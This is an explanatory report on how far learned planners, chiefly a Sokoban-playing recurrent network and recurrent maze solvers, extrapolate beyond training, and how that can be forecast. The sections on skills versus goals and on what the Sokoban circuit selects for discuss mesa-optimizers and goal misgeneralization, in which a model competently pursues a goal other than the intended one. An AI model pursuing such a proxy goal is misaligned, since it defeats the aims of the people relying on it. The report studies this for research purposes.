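# How far learned planning extends beyond its training, and how well that can be predicted

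## What it means for planning to extend beyond training

Learned planning is a trained model's ability to work out a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, using a procedure it learned from practice problems rather than one a programmer wrote. The practice problems, which might be mazes, box-pushing puzzles, sums or programming tasks, make up its training distribution, along with how often each occurs. A problem outside that range, such as a maze larger than any in training, is out-of-distribution. Some models can solve problems many times larger than those they trained on, while others fail almost as soon as problems get larger than the training problems. Anyone who wants to use a model for harder work than its developers tested needs to know in advance which kind it is.

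### Plans, search and learned planners

Classical AI planning, the field that builds planning programs by hand, has an exact definition of a plan. A state is the set of facts that hold at one moment (the robot is in room A, the ball is in room B). An action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A plan is a sequence of actions. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines a plan as valid if every action is applicable in the state that the earlier actions produced and the final state satisfies the goal. A plan of a thousand actions is therefore invalid if even one of them is impossible when the robot reaches it.

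That definition leaves open what goes on inside a model that produces plans. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) also treats a plan as a sequence of future actions, but adds two tests for whether a network has one. First, a probe, which is a simple model trained to read specific information from a network's internal activations, must recover the future actions with reasonable accuracy. Second, when researchers alter those activations, the network's actions must change to match. The second test is needed because a probe can pick up information that the network carries but never uses. Search is a stronger notion, in which the system generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the best. A network could have a plan without searching, for instance by improving a single draft.

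Researchers disagree somewhat over what counts as planning. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, require an agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act under their influence. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, prefer to judge by behaviour, and say a planner should cope easily with new situations, learn from relatively little data, and do better when it has more time to compute. They also give the basic reason to expect planning to extend beyond training. A direct mapping from inputs to answers will struggle to cover, say, the value of every chess position, while a planner can work out the answer for the position at hand.

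The behavioural definition, however, makes coping with new situations part of being a planner, so the claim that planners cope with new situations would be true by definition. A learned planner here therefore means a trained model that meets Bush and colleagues' three conditions on problems like those it was trained on, regardless of how it performs on larger ones. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly reverse-engineers one example, a Sokoban network.

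"Learned optimizer" is a narrower term than "learned planner". *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it internally searches a space of possible outputs, policies or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. If training produces a model that is itself an optimizer, the paper calls that model a mesa-optimizer. This report uses "learned optimizer" in that sense, although the term can also mean a weight-update rule obtained by meta-training. A system that produces good results is not necessarily an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, for example, but it runs no search. A network that refines one draft plan by rules of thumb may therefore be a learned planner without being a learned optimizer.

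### Extrapolation axes

Test problems can be harder than training problems in several ways, and a model may handle one but not another. An extrapolation axis is the one property in which the test problems differ from the training problems. Common axes are size (a wider maze), number of steps in the solution, layout (loops, or many turns), naming (the same objects under unfamiliar labels) and task duration, usually measured by how long a skilled person would need. A model's range is how far along an axis it maintains a stated success rate. A collapse is a drop in success to near zero over a short stretch of the axis. Length generalization means correct performance on inputs or solutions longer than any in training.

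It is easy to measure the wrong axis, such as the length of the input instead of the size of the problem. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization*, point out that "1 + 1234" is a shorter string than "123 + 123" but a larger problem, because it involves a fourth digit. Problems can also grow along more than one axis at once. Sarrof and colleagues separate longer plans over a fixed set of objects from longer plans with more objects than appeared in training, because the second kind also introduces unfamiliar object names.

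Neuhaus, Tanchotikul and colleagues (2026) trained versions of an open seven-billion-parameter model to guide a player across a grid to a treasure without stepping into a lake (*In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs*). The 1,000 training maps ranged from 3×3 to 6×6 cells. One of the best versions received the map as coordinates and wrote out a chain of thought (intermediate steps before the answer) that combined coordinates with a description of each move. It solved 95% of new maps at the trained sizes and 92% of larger maps, from 7×7 to 10×10.

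This apparent near-perfect extension is partly due to easy test problems. A 10×10 map with the treasure four cells from the player is a small problem with a lot of floor around it. When the treasure was placed at least six cells away along one side of the grid, farther than any training map allowed, most versions' scores fell quickly toward zero as the maps grew, though the better formats held up much longer.

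Two 10×10 maps can place the treasure equally far from the player and still differ in how often the shortest path turns. It might turn once on one map, while lakes force eight turns on the other. Neuhaus and colleagues found that accuracy dropped sharply on maps with many turns. Further training on such maps recovered much of the loss, which suggests the models lacked experience more than capacity. It is true that these models generalized to larger maps, but that description is misleading because it leaves out their difficulty with paths that turn often.

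### Why training data cannot settle the matter

Suppose every maze in a training set has a solution of at most ten steps. One rule that solves them all is to search until a path is found. Another is to search ten steps ahead and, if that fails, head straight for the exit through whatever is in the way. The rules first differ when a maze needs eleven steps, so adding a million shorter mazes to the training set would not distinguish them.

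The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* recounts a well-known philosophical version of this, in which Saul Kripke's imaginary sceptic asks a person who has never dealt with numbers above 57 how they know they have always meant addition by "plus". Their past sums fit addition, but they could also have meant "quaddition", which matches addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5.

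Counting shows that data alone don't favor any answer at an unseen input. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026), Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland consider a function with finitely many inputs and k possible answers. If u inputs remain unseen, k^u functions fit the data, and at any one unseen input, the same number of these functions give each of the k answers. Their example uses the numbers 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps around at 19, and the data f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. The obvious fit, f(x) = x, gives 0 at x = 0. The function f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) also fits, because the added product is zero at all three points, but it gives 9 at x = 0. Altogether 19^16 functions fit, about 288 quintillion, and they are split evenly among the 19 possible answers at x = 0.

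The learner picks f(x) = x because of a preference it had before it saw the data, known as an inductive bias. Preferring low-degree formulas works here but fails badly for other simple functions, such as rounding down to the nearest ten. A learner also cannot justify its bias purely from success on earlier problems. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting argument applies when each earlier problem is a data point and the next problem is the unseen case.

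Chen and colleagues prove a corresponding theorem for problem size. Training on sums of up to N digits provides no information about digit N + 1 unless the learner has a prior assumption that every digit follows the same procedure. A model that has seen only three-digit numbers may learn to ignore everything past the third digit. They add that even a few five-digit examples can change this, because a model that ignored the later digits would then get some of its training problems wrong.

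Many trained networks do extrapolate. These results allow for that because the counting argument weighs all functions equally, whereas training strongly favors some functions over others. The theorems show that the training data alone cannot predict whether a network will extrapolate. High accuracy on new problems of the trained sizes is not enough to predict it either. As Wei (2026) notes in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, the usual statistical guarantees assume that test problems come from the training distribution, and an input of length 100 falls outside the range of a training set that stops at length 16.

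Even a reliably good bias may not be enough in practice. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) considers a learner that always finds the simplest rule consistent with its data, and warns that it may settle on the correct rule only once the training inputs are impractically long. A forecaster therefore needs either to know something about the learner, ideally the procedure it has acquired, or to measure success at several points along the axis and extrapolate.

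### Skills and goals can part ways

The same gap in the data affects what a model pursues. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent would earn the same reward throughout training whether its goal was to reach a door or to reach something red. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it might competently go to either.

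For this reason, *2-D Robustness*, a short note from the same project, proposes treating robustness as two quantities. Skill generalization means that a model remains competent out-of-distribution, whatever goal it is pursuing. Goal generalization means that it still pursues the intended goal there.

Suppose a courier works for years in a small town and then moves to a city. The courier is meant to hand each parcel to its addressee. In the town somebody was always at home, so getting a parcel to the door also got it into the addressee's hands.

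- Skill and goal both carry over: the courier finds every address and comes back later if nobody answers.
- Only the goal carries over: the courier gets lost among the one-way streets, still looking for the addressee.
- Neither carries over: the courier gets lost and leaves parcels on whichever doorsteps turn up.
- Only the skill carries over: the courier reaches every address ahead of schedule and leaves each parcel on an empty doorstep.

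The last case, goal misgeneralization, is the one that ordinary improvement can make worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a planner with one component that predicts the results of its actions and another that scores those results. Better predictions make the planner less clumsy, but if the scoring is biased, they also make it more effective at reaching the wrong outcome. This is more worrying if skills tend to extend further than goals, as *A central AI alignment problem* argues.

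The two axes may not separate cleanly. *2-D Robustness* concedes that there is no obvious way to measure them, and commenters pointed out that a weak planner's mistakes can look like a strong planner's odd preferences. One reply was that experiments often help distinguish the two, for example by testing how a little extra training or a different prompt changes the behaviour. That seems right for most practical cases, though each case still requires judgement.

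### The simplest forecast

Suppose a solution takes n steps and the model gets each step wrong with probability e, independently of the others. If any error ruins the result, the chance of success is (1 − e)^n. With e = 0.001, the model solves a 100-step problem about 90% of the time and a 1,000-step problem about 37% of the time.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the range, meaning the number of steps after which success falls to a chosen level s. This is about ln(s) / ln(1 − e). For a 50% success rate, the range is 69 steps at e = 0.01 and 693 at e = 0.001. Raising single-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% therefore extends the range tenfold, though the gain would look trivial on a test of short problems.

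The formula also determines how gradually success declines. With e = 0.001, success falls to 90% at about 105 steps and to 10% at about 2,300, a 22-fold increase in steps, and the ratio is nearly the same for any small e. The formula therefore rules out a collapse within a few extra steps, though success can still collapse when difficulty is measured in other units. In a puzzle where each added piece doubles the number of moves, adding only four or five pieces increases the moves 22-fold, so success that declines gradually with each move drops sharply with each piece.

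The forecast depends on three assumptions, each of which can fail. One is that the error rate e stays constant. *LEAD* (2026) finds that errors in long reasoning tasks concentrate on a few hard steps. If one step in a 1,000-step task always fails and the others never do, the average error rate is 0.001 but the success rate is zero. If that step comes late, tests on shorter versions of the task won't reveal it.

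The formula's assumption that steps succeed or fail independently also breaks down. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a plan and all the information they needed, leaving them only to keep a running sum. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, accuracy on later turns fell, even in larger models. Models trained to reason before answering did not show this effect. Dependence can also make success more likely than the formula predicts. A model that misreads the rules of one puzzle in ten and plays the rest perfectly will succeed 90% of the time at any length, whereas the formula predicts that its success rate will fall towards zero as the puzzles get longer.

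Finally, the formula leaves out error correction. A model that catches and repairs nine errors in ten has an effective e of 0.0001, which raises success at 1,000 steps back to about 90%. Wei compares copying videotapes, where noise builds up with each copy, with copying digital discs, where every small disturbance is corrected to a 0 or a 1. A network that Wei built on the digital principle trained on 16-digit addition and then added million-digit numbers with 100% accuracy.

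Current systems still do worse on long chains of steps. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for working 3D worlds and groups the results by number of steps. On one of its tasks, the score of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 dropped sharply at around five steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra declined more gradually, to roughly a fifth of its short-chain score at 13 steps. The same model stayed comparatively stable when it ran inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool, so the error rate depends on the tools around a model as well as on its training. Because developers do not publish their models' full training data, outsiders can measure the decline but do not know whether 13 steps lies beyond the training distribution.

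## A Sokoban-playing network whose planning circuit is known

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can push only one box at a time and can never pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level impossible to finish. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, so computer scientists believe no algorithm can solve every level quickly. Researchers often use it to test planning programs.

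In 2019, Guez and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a network that learns to play Sokoban well. They gave it no simulator of the game and no search procedure. It learned by model-free reinforcement learning. It tried moves and received rewards and penalties, and training adjusted its weights to increase its reward.

The DRC is a recurrent network, which applies the same weights repeatedly, so researchers can run it for more steps at test time than in training. The best-studied version, DRC(3,3), has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each layer stores 32 channels, which are grids with one number for each square of the level, so the network's memory has the same layout as the level. A layer updates each square by combining the values at that square and its eight neighbours, using a small set of weights, called a kernel,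 that is the same for every square. Each layer also receives a coarse summary of the whole grid. An ordinary output layer then uses all the numbers in the last layer to select a move up, down, left or right.

In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) with 1.29 million parameters and released it for others to study. Its 900,000 training levels were all 10×10 squares, including a wall border, and had four boxes and four targets. The network earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it put on a target, and lost 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. After training for about two billion steps, it solved 99.3% of new levels of the same kind. It also solved 76.6% of "medium" levels, which are the same size but harder, as a smaller DRC had failed at each one ten times.

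### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of what happens inside this network in *Interpreting learned search*. Taufeeque and colleagues published a revised version, the *Path Channels* paper, at the ICLR 2026 conference.

They found that 59 of the network's 96 channels, which they call path channels, hold its plan. Thirty of these each represent one direction of movement for either a box or the player, and the other 29 combine directions. A high value in a box-down channel at some square means that a box on that square will get pushed down. A route is a series of neighbouring squares, each marked with the direction that leads to the next. Because the network stores its plan on the map in this way, a longer route doesn't need a bigger memory, only a grid with more squares.

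This scheme would create a conflict if two boxes had to cross the same square in different directions, so the network uses separate channels for different times. Short-term channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and long-term channels cover moves about ten to fifty steps ahead. The network keeps the later crossing in a long-term channel until the first box has gone through, then moves it to a short-term one.

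Suppose a box sits above and to the left of its target and can reach it by moving down and then right, or right and then down. Some kernels use the picture of the level to start one trail leading away from the box and another leading into the target. Other kernels then lengthen both trails. Straight-line kernels copy a direction to the next square, forward from the box and backward from the target. Turning kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, for instance from down to right. The straight-line kernels have larger weights, so a trail tends to run straight until something blocks it. Walls and targets add negative activation, which stops the trail from extending past them.

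Bush and colleagues had already seen trails grow from both ends when they decoded plans from a DRC they trained separately. They compared the process to bidirectional search, a standard method that searches from the start and the goal at the same time.

Soon both routes are on the grid, and the down and right channels are both active at the box's square. Short-term channels for different directions suppress each other wherever they overlap. The slightly stronger channel weakens the other, which then suppresses it less, and the stronger one soon takes over. Taufeeque and colleagues call this the winner-takes-all mechanism. In their example level, which had two equally good routes, one route dominated within the first few steps. When they set the weights between the down and right channels to zero, both routes stayed active and the network never settled on one.

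The kernels that lengthen a trail can also erase it. On one 20×20 level, the trail growing backward from the target reached a junction where it could either continue straight or turn. It continued straight, rounded a corner and hit a wall. Activation at the wall square became strongly negative, and the extension kernels passed this negative activation back along the trail toward the junction. The straight branch weakened, the turn took over, and the new branch met the trail coming from the box. (An earlier and much simpler maze network also works by eliminating dead ends, as *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes.)

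The network must also turn the boxes' routes into moves for the player. To push a box down, the player must stand on the square above it, so the player's channels copy the box's trail one square higher. They also extend a trail from the player to the box. Four more channels pick out the move at the player's current square, and another four spread that move across the whole grid, where the output layer reads it.

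### Tests of the account

To check that the path channels carry the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues removed their memory by replacing the stored values with those the network would compute from a blank state, given only the previous picture of the level. This reduced the success rate on medium levels by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5%. The number of channels does not fully explain the gap, since removing the memory of 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced success by 41.3%.

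They also edited channels to make the network take a different move from the one it was about to take. This worked 86.3% of the time with the box channels, about 99% with the channels that hold the next move, and only 53.2% with the player's channels. They point out that the player's channels affect behaviour only when the player is not pushing a box, and that the test did not exclude cases where the player was pushing one.

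The evidence on dead ends is more mixed. When the researchers made the negative activation at the wall positive, the plan on the 20×20 level ran straight through the wall, as their account predicts. They then looked through 512 levels for moments when part of a trail suddenly faded next to a square with negative activation. Flipping the sign of that activation prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term channels. They attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative activation in the short-term channels, including the winner-takes-all competition. This is plausible, but their account of dead ends is still less well supported for the short-term channels.

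Their detailed account covers a single trained network, and they could not label 21 of its channels. Bush and colleagues found some evidence that other DRCs plan similarly. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then edited their own network's activations so that its plan avoided the short route. With edits to the third layer, the player walked the long way round in 98.8% of attempts, and in separate levels it pushed a box the long way round in 80.6%. With random edits of similar size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%.

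### What extra thinking time does

Researchers can give the network more time to compute by showing it the opening position repeatedly and ignoring the moves it chooses. Each repetition is called a thinking step. Guez and colleagues found that up to ten thinking steps raised success on medium levels by about 5%. In the 2024 replication by Taufeeque and colleagues, six steps raised it by 4.7%, and the benefit shrank slightly beyond 16 steps.

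Extra thinking time helps because activation in the circuit moves only one square each time a layer applies its kernels, so the two ends of a long route need several steps to meet. On the 20×20 level, the trails had grown only seven to ten squares from the box and the target after four steps. A network that starts pushing immediately may therefore be following an incomplete plan. This fits the results on levels that the network solved with six thinking steps but failed with none. In the failed attempts, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early.

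The trained network also gains planning time on its own. It has no action for standing still, so it sometimes walks in a small loop before touching a box, even though it loses 0.1 points with every step. Its plan grew by about 2.0 squares per step during these loops, compared with 1.4 at similar moments in other levels. Giving the network six thinking steps at the start eliminated about three quarters of the early loops. The researchers also trained new versions that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, and these stood still in place of many of the loops. Most loops seem to help with planning, though some are probably accidents.

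### More boxes and larger grids

There was good reason to expect this network to extend beyond its training levels. A kernel that works the same way on every square builds in the assumption that the rules are the same everywhere, which is the kind of prior assumption Chen and colleagues' theorem requires.

The simplest way to test extrapolation is to add boxes. Guez and colleagues kept the grid at 10×10 and raised the number of boxes from the four used in training to seven. The success rate fell by only 3.5% for DRC(3,3), compared with 18.5% for DRC(1,1), which has one layer and runs it once per move, and 34% for an earlier agent built to plan with a learned model of the game. This is a good result, but the extra boxes leave the distance from a box to its target much the same, so it does not test longer routes.

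The kernels can run on a grid of any size, but the output layer works only on 10×10 levels. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that layer with probes that read the next move at every square and combine the results into one choice. The probes have 135 parameters, compared with about 800,000 in the original layer. They let the researchers run the planning part of the network on larger levels without retraining it.

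They tested this version on a public collection of levels made by people. It solved 221 of the 486 levels that fitted within the training size (45%), 38 of the 203 with only one side longer than 10 squares (19%), and 64 of the 484 with both sides longer than 10 (13%). The largest levels it solved measured 18×21 and 14×27, nearly four times the area of a training level.

The differences among those three percentages can't be attributed to size alone, because the larger levels also tend to be harder in other ways, and many have more boxes. Results for the separate sets that make up the collection show how much these other difficulties matter. The network solved 74% of the larger levels in a set called Sokoban Jr. 1, but none of the 40 levels in Nabokosmos, which has no larger levels. Within a single set, the effect of size looks milder. In Sokoban Jr. 1 the success rate was 85% overall and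 74% on the larger levels, and in Simple Sokoban it was 56% and 47%. Even these comparisons don't isolate size, since the larger levels within a set may also be harder in other ways.

On medium levels, the probes also matched the original output layer's move only 77.9% of the time. Many of the disagreements are presumably harmless, because there is often more than one good next move, but a single bad push can make a level unsolvable. Some of the failures may therefore come from the probes rather than the plan. For the same reason, the 45% success rate on small levels can't be compared directly with the 99.3% from the original tests.

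On most of these sets, two to four thinking steps often helped a little, and further steps usually added nothing. But the network solved one large level only after 128 thinking steps, and it solved another with up to 16 steps but failed with 32 or more.

The network can also fail for reasons that have little to do with size. On one simple level it kept trying to put two boxes on the same target. It plans a route for each box separately and has no single representation of the whole position, which may explain this failure.

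### Why long plans fade

To test route length separately from difficulty, the 2024 team built a family of zig-zag levels in which the player takes boxes from the left side to targets on the right through a series of vertical lanes. The route is long but poses no real puzzle, and adding and extending lanes makes it longer. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network solved every size up to 15×15 and failed at 16×16 and above, no matter how many thinking steps they gave it. On the larger levels it pushed the boxes through some of the lanes but never found the rest of the route.

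This limit is very sharp, because the length of a zig-zag route grows roughly with the area of the grid, and the route at 16×16 is only about 14% longer than at 15×15. If the network had a small, independent chance of error at each step, as in the simplest forecast, it would probably have failed on some smaller levels and solved some larger ones. Lack of time doesn't explain the limit either, because thinking steps would have fixed that. The probes are probably not at fault, since they worked on every size up to 15×15.

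Taufeeque and colleagues found the cause in the path channels. On a 40×40 version of the level with the dead end, the activation in these channels decays as the trail gets longer, and nothing restores it. Far enough from the box or the target, too little activation remains to extend the plan.

Training did not penalize slow fading. On a 10×10 level, a signal that fades slowly works about as well as one that doesn't fade, because the trails meet before the fading matters.

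The researchers then tried to fix the problem by hand, without further training, by multiplying the weights of the kernels that update and maintain the network's hidden state by 1.2. The network could then solve zig-zag levels up to 25×25, where the route is almost three times as long as at 15×15. It also solved the level with the dead end at sizes up to 40×40, whereas the original network had solved it at 20×20 but failed at 30×30. On much larger levels the signal still faded.

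Larger factors can extend the plan further, but they make the network brittle. With a factor of 1.4 on the 40×40 level, the plan got stuck in a loop and could not backtrack, while activation elsewhere on the grid changed rapidly and at random. Scaling all the network's weights, or only the kernels of the path channels, worked less well.

A simple calculation shows why such a small change has such a large effect. Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that 0.8 of the signal survives each square and the network needs at least 0.05 of the original signal to continue the trail. After n squares the signal is 0.8^n of the original, so the trail can reach ln(0.05) / ln(0.8) squares, or about 13. Since trails grow from both ends, the box and the target could be about 26 squares apart along the route.

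Multiplying the signal by 1.2 at each square (a gain of 1.2) raises the surviving fraction to 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96. The reach becomes ln(0.05) / ln(0.96), or about 73 squares, more than five times what it was without the gain. At a gain of 1.25 the signal stays constant, and above that it grows without limit. With a gain of 1.4, for example, the surviving fraction is 1.12, and the signal is nearly ten times its original strength after 20 squares.

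The real network is more complicated, because its activations have a maximum size and its channels interact, but the calculation matches the main results. Any gain below the tipping point limits the network's reach, which is why the repaired network still fails on very large levels. Above the tipping point, the network would amplify wrong trails along with right ones. That could explain why it stopped being able to abandon a bad route, although the researchers did not trace that failure in detail.

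The formula has the same form as the earlier one for success over many steps, with signal loss per square in place of the error rate. But here the signal falls gradually, rather than the success rate, and success depends on whether the signal stays above a threshold. The network can therefore perform perfectly up to some length and fail completely just beyond it. A forecaster who looked only at success rates on smaller zig-zags would have had no warning, because they were all 100%.

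Nobody predicted the limit from the circuit. The 2024 team discovered it by trying larger levels, and the explanation came later. Someone who already knew about the path channels could have measured the decay on ordinary levels and predicted that some maximum length existed. Predicting 15×15 would have been much harder, because the decay depends on how several layers interact, and the researchers don't yet understand some of the influences. For example, trails tend to head toward boxes and targets, but only when the box and target are within about 10 to 15 squares of each other.

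The repair is still strong evidence that signal decay limited the network's range, since strengthening the signal extended it. Very few explanations of a network's limits have passed this kind of test.

### What the circuit is selecting for

The network's skill is a separate question from what its plans aim at and whether that aim matches the reward. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the network is a mesa-optimizer, or learned optimizer, and Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call it a concrete example of one in their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*. In 2024 the group had tentatively concluded that the network did not search by comparing the values of several plans, because they could not find where it represented those values. They now think the strength of activation in the path channels serves as the value, since it determines which routes the network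 keeps.

Whether that meets the definition from Hubinger and colleagues is debatable. The network holds competing routes at once and keeps the stronger one. But the slides describe only "sort of a value function", and a trail's strength is a much looser measure than an explicit score for a finished plan. The label seems reasonable as long as readers don't take it to mean that the network lists complete plans and ranks them.

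If activation strength is the score, it differs slightly from the training reward, which subtracted 0.1 points for every step and so favoured the shorter of two working routes. The researchers found that the path channels do not represent route length. The network chooses whichever route connects first. Since trails grow one square at a time, the first route to connect is usually also the shortest, so on ordinary levels both criteria select the same route.

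To separate them, Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with a 13-square route on the left and a 7-square route on the right. They wrote both routes into the network's starting state, leaving two squares out of each. Both routes reached the target, but the left one arrived with stronger activation because it came in along a straight line. The network chose the 13-square route and deleted the 7-square one. When they left out three squares on the left and two on the right, the network chose the 7-square route.

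The mismatch is mild. The longer route lowers the score by at least 0.6 points, compared with the 10 points earned for finishing the level. The network still gets the boxes onto the targets, unlike the game-playing agents that skilfully pursue the wrong goal. The researchers had to plant nearly finished plans in the network's memory to produce the mismatch. It might occur naturally on a level with a long, straight route and a short one full of turns, because straight trails are stronger, but the planted example does not establish that.

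The network does seem to have information about route length elsewhere. During training, a separate output learned to predict future reward, which depends heavily on how many steps remain. The researchers think it probably does this by counting the active squares in the path channels. The circuit that chooses between routes does not take length into account, but someone who looked only at the reward prediction could reasonably conclude that the network plans using route length.

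## Maze-solving networks that scale in size but fail on loops

The Sokoban network stopped working once its routes grew too long. A related family of maze solvers, called deep thinking networks, extends much further beyond its training. Some that were trained only on mazes of 9×9 squares solved mazes with nearly 500 times the area, but they usually fail on a 9×9 maze that contains a loop.

### Running one block for longer

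Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, introduced the design. The first layer turns a picture of the maze into a grid of numbers. A block of four layers updates the grid, then runs again on its own output as many times as the researchers choose. Each run of the block is one iteration. Three final layers turn the grid into an answer. (Looped transformers apply the same idea to language models.)

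Like the Sokoban network, the maze-solving network has layers that work locally, so it can take a maze of any size but needs more iterations for larger ones.

The sizes of the 50,000 training mazes include walls as squares, so a 9×9 maze has only 5×5 cells to walk through. The picture shows the two ends of the route in green and red. The network has to mark every square on the route and no others, and one wrong square makes the whole answer a failure. It learns by comparing its answers with the correct ones, whereas the Sokoban network learned from rewards.

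The program that generated the training mazes moved randomly from cell to cell, removing a wall whenever it entered a new cell and backtracking when it had no new cell to enter. It never opened a second way into a visited cell, so the mazes contain no loops, and exactly one route connects any two cells.

Networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half of a set of 13×13 mazes when they ran for 20 iterations, and more than 70% when they ran for 25. Ordinary networks, which have separate weights in every layer, did worse at the same depth, and they have no block to repeat for extra iterations.

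### Overthinking

In one example from Schwarzschild and colleagues, the network reached the right answer, held it for two iterations and then changed a few squares. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) called this problem overthinking and found that it severely limits the original design. The design's accuracy on 13×13 mazes peaked at about 86% after 40 iterations and then fell with further iterations. It solved none of the 59×59 mazes, which need hundreds of iterations.

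Bansal and colleagues made two changes. The first, recall, feeds the picture of the maze back into the network at every iteration. The original network receives the maze only at the start. After that, its only record of the walls is in the grid of numbers it keeps rewriting, and small distortions can build up until that record is useless.

The second change is to the training. A network that always trains with 30 iterations can learn steps that work only at a particular iteration, such as the last. Bansal and colleagues therefore ran the block for a random number of iterations, then trained the network to reach the answer in a random number of further iterations, starting from that partial result. The network has to learn to improve whatever partial solution it starts with.

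To test whether this worked, researchers ran networks for 50 iterations on one 13×13 maze, then replaced the grid of numbers with one from a different maze. Networks with recall discarded the other maze's solution and solved their own maze at least 97% of the time, while networks without recall never did. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) later reports that the released maze network solved all 32 test mazes, each 9×9, at every iteration from 25 to 120, so it no longer loses answers it has found.

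Bansal and colleagues tried the changes on two other tasks. In prefix sums, the network takes a string of zeros and ones and outputs, for each position, whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. In chess puzzles, it must find the best next move.

| Task | Training problems | Test problems | Original design | With both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix sums | 32 bits | 512 bits | 0% | 97% |
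| Mazes | 9×9 | 59×59 | 0% | 97% |
| Chess puzzles | easiest 600,000 | next 100,000 | 79% | 83% |

Recall accounts for most of the gain on the first two tasks. On prefix sums, networks with recall alone reached 96% accuracy, compared with 11% for networks with only the new training method. On 59×59 mazes, networks with recall alone averaged 83% and varied widely between training runs. Adding the new training method raised the average to 97% and nearly eliminated the variation. These averages slightly overstate performance because they exclude networks that failed to reach 99% accuracy in training, including one in five of the maze networks with recall.

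The maze networks also worked on mazes much larger than 59×59. With 2,000 iterations they solved 74 of 100 mazes measuring 201×201, and 20 of the 26 failures had a single wrong pixel. One network solved an 801×801 maze with 20,000 iterations.

On chess, accuracy rose by only four percentage points, and on still harder puzzles it levelled off. A chessboard always has 64 squares, so solving a harder puzzle is not just a matter of applying the same rule over a larger area. Puzzles are rated by how well human players do on them, which Schwarzschild and colleagues concede may be a poor guide to how much computation they need. Harder puzzles may depend on patterns that are rare in the easy ones, which extra iterations would not supply, but this is a guess because nobody has worked out what these networks do on chess.

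### Why some training runs extend and others don't

Even with recall, two networks with the same design and training data can differ greatly in how large a problem they can solve. Bear, Prügel-Bennett and Hare (2024), in *Rethinking Deep Thinking*, trained 30 small recall networks on 32-bit prefix sums, and only two of them exceeded 90% on 512-bit strings. The weights in such networks usually let the signal grow a little with each iteration, which is harmless over 30 iterations but can ruin the result over hundreds. This growth is the opposite of the fading that limited the Sokoban network.

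Bear and colleagues then constrained the block so that each iteration slightly shrinks the difference between any two internal states. With this constraint, 28 of 30 networks passed 90%. They kept the shrinkage slight because a network that settles too quickly cannot carry information across a large problem. However, when they trained constrained networks on 9×9 mazes, many learned trivial solutions that did not extend to larger mazes, so the researchers trained on 17×17 mazes instead.

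In *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) looked for a property that distinguishes networks that benefit from extra iterations from those that don't. They call a network path independent if, for a given problem, it ends up behaving the same way whatever internal state it starts from. For example, repeatedly replacing x with (x + 1)/2 is path independent because x approaches 1 from any starting number. If the rule instead replaces x with x + 1, the result depends on the starting number and on how many times the rule runs, so the process isn't path independent.

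The researchers measured this by running a network on the same problem twice, the second time starting from the final state it had reached on a different problem. A score of 1 means the two end states point in the same direction. On 13×13 mazes, a network that scored 1.00 solved every maze, while one that scored 0.32 solved 87%. When the researchers searched for starting states that would mislead the networks, the lower-scoring network's accuracy dropped to zero, while the higher-scoring one still solved every maze.

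Path independence seems to improve accuracy causally, at least on prefix sums. Anil and colleagues retrained 12 networks with random starting states or random numbers of iterations, and both path independence and accuracy rose. When they penalized path independence in training, both fell. A forecaster can calculate the path-independence score without knowing any correct answers, so it is a useful early check on whether a network will work on larger problems.

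### Changing the layout

These maze tests enlarged the mazes but kept the same general layout. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, varied the layout too. They used the best maze network from Bansal and colleagues, which they call DT-Net, and the best from Anil and colleagues, which they call PI-Net. PI-Net uses a numerical solver to look for a fixed point, an internal state that the network's block leaves unchanged, rather than running the block a set number of times.

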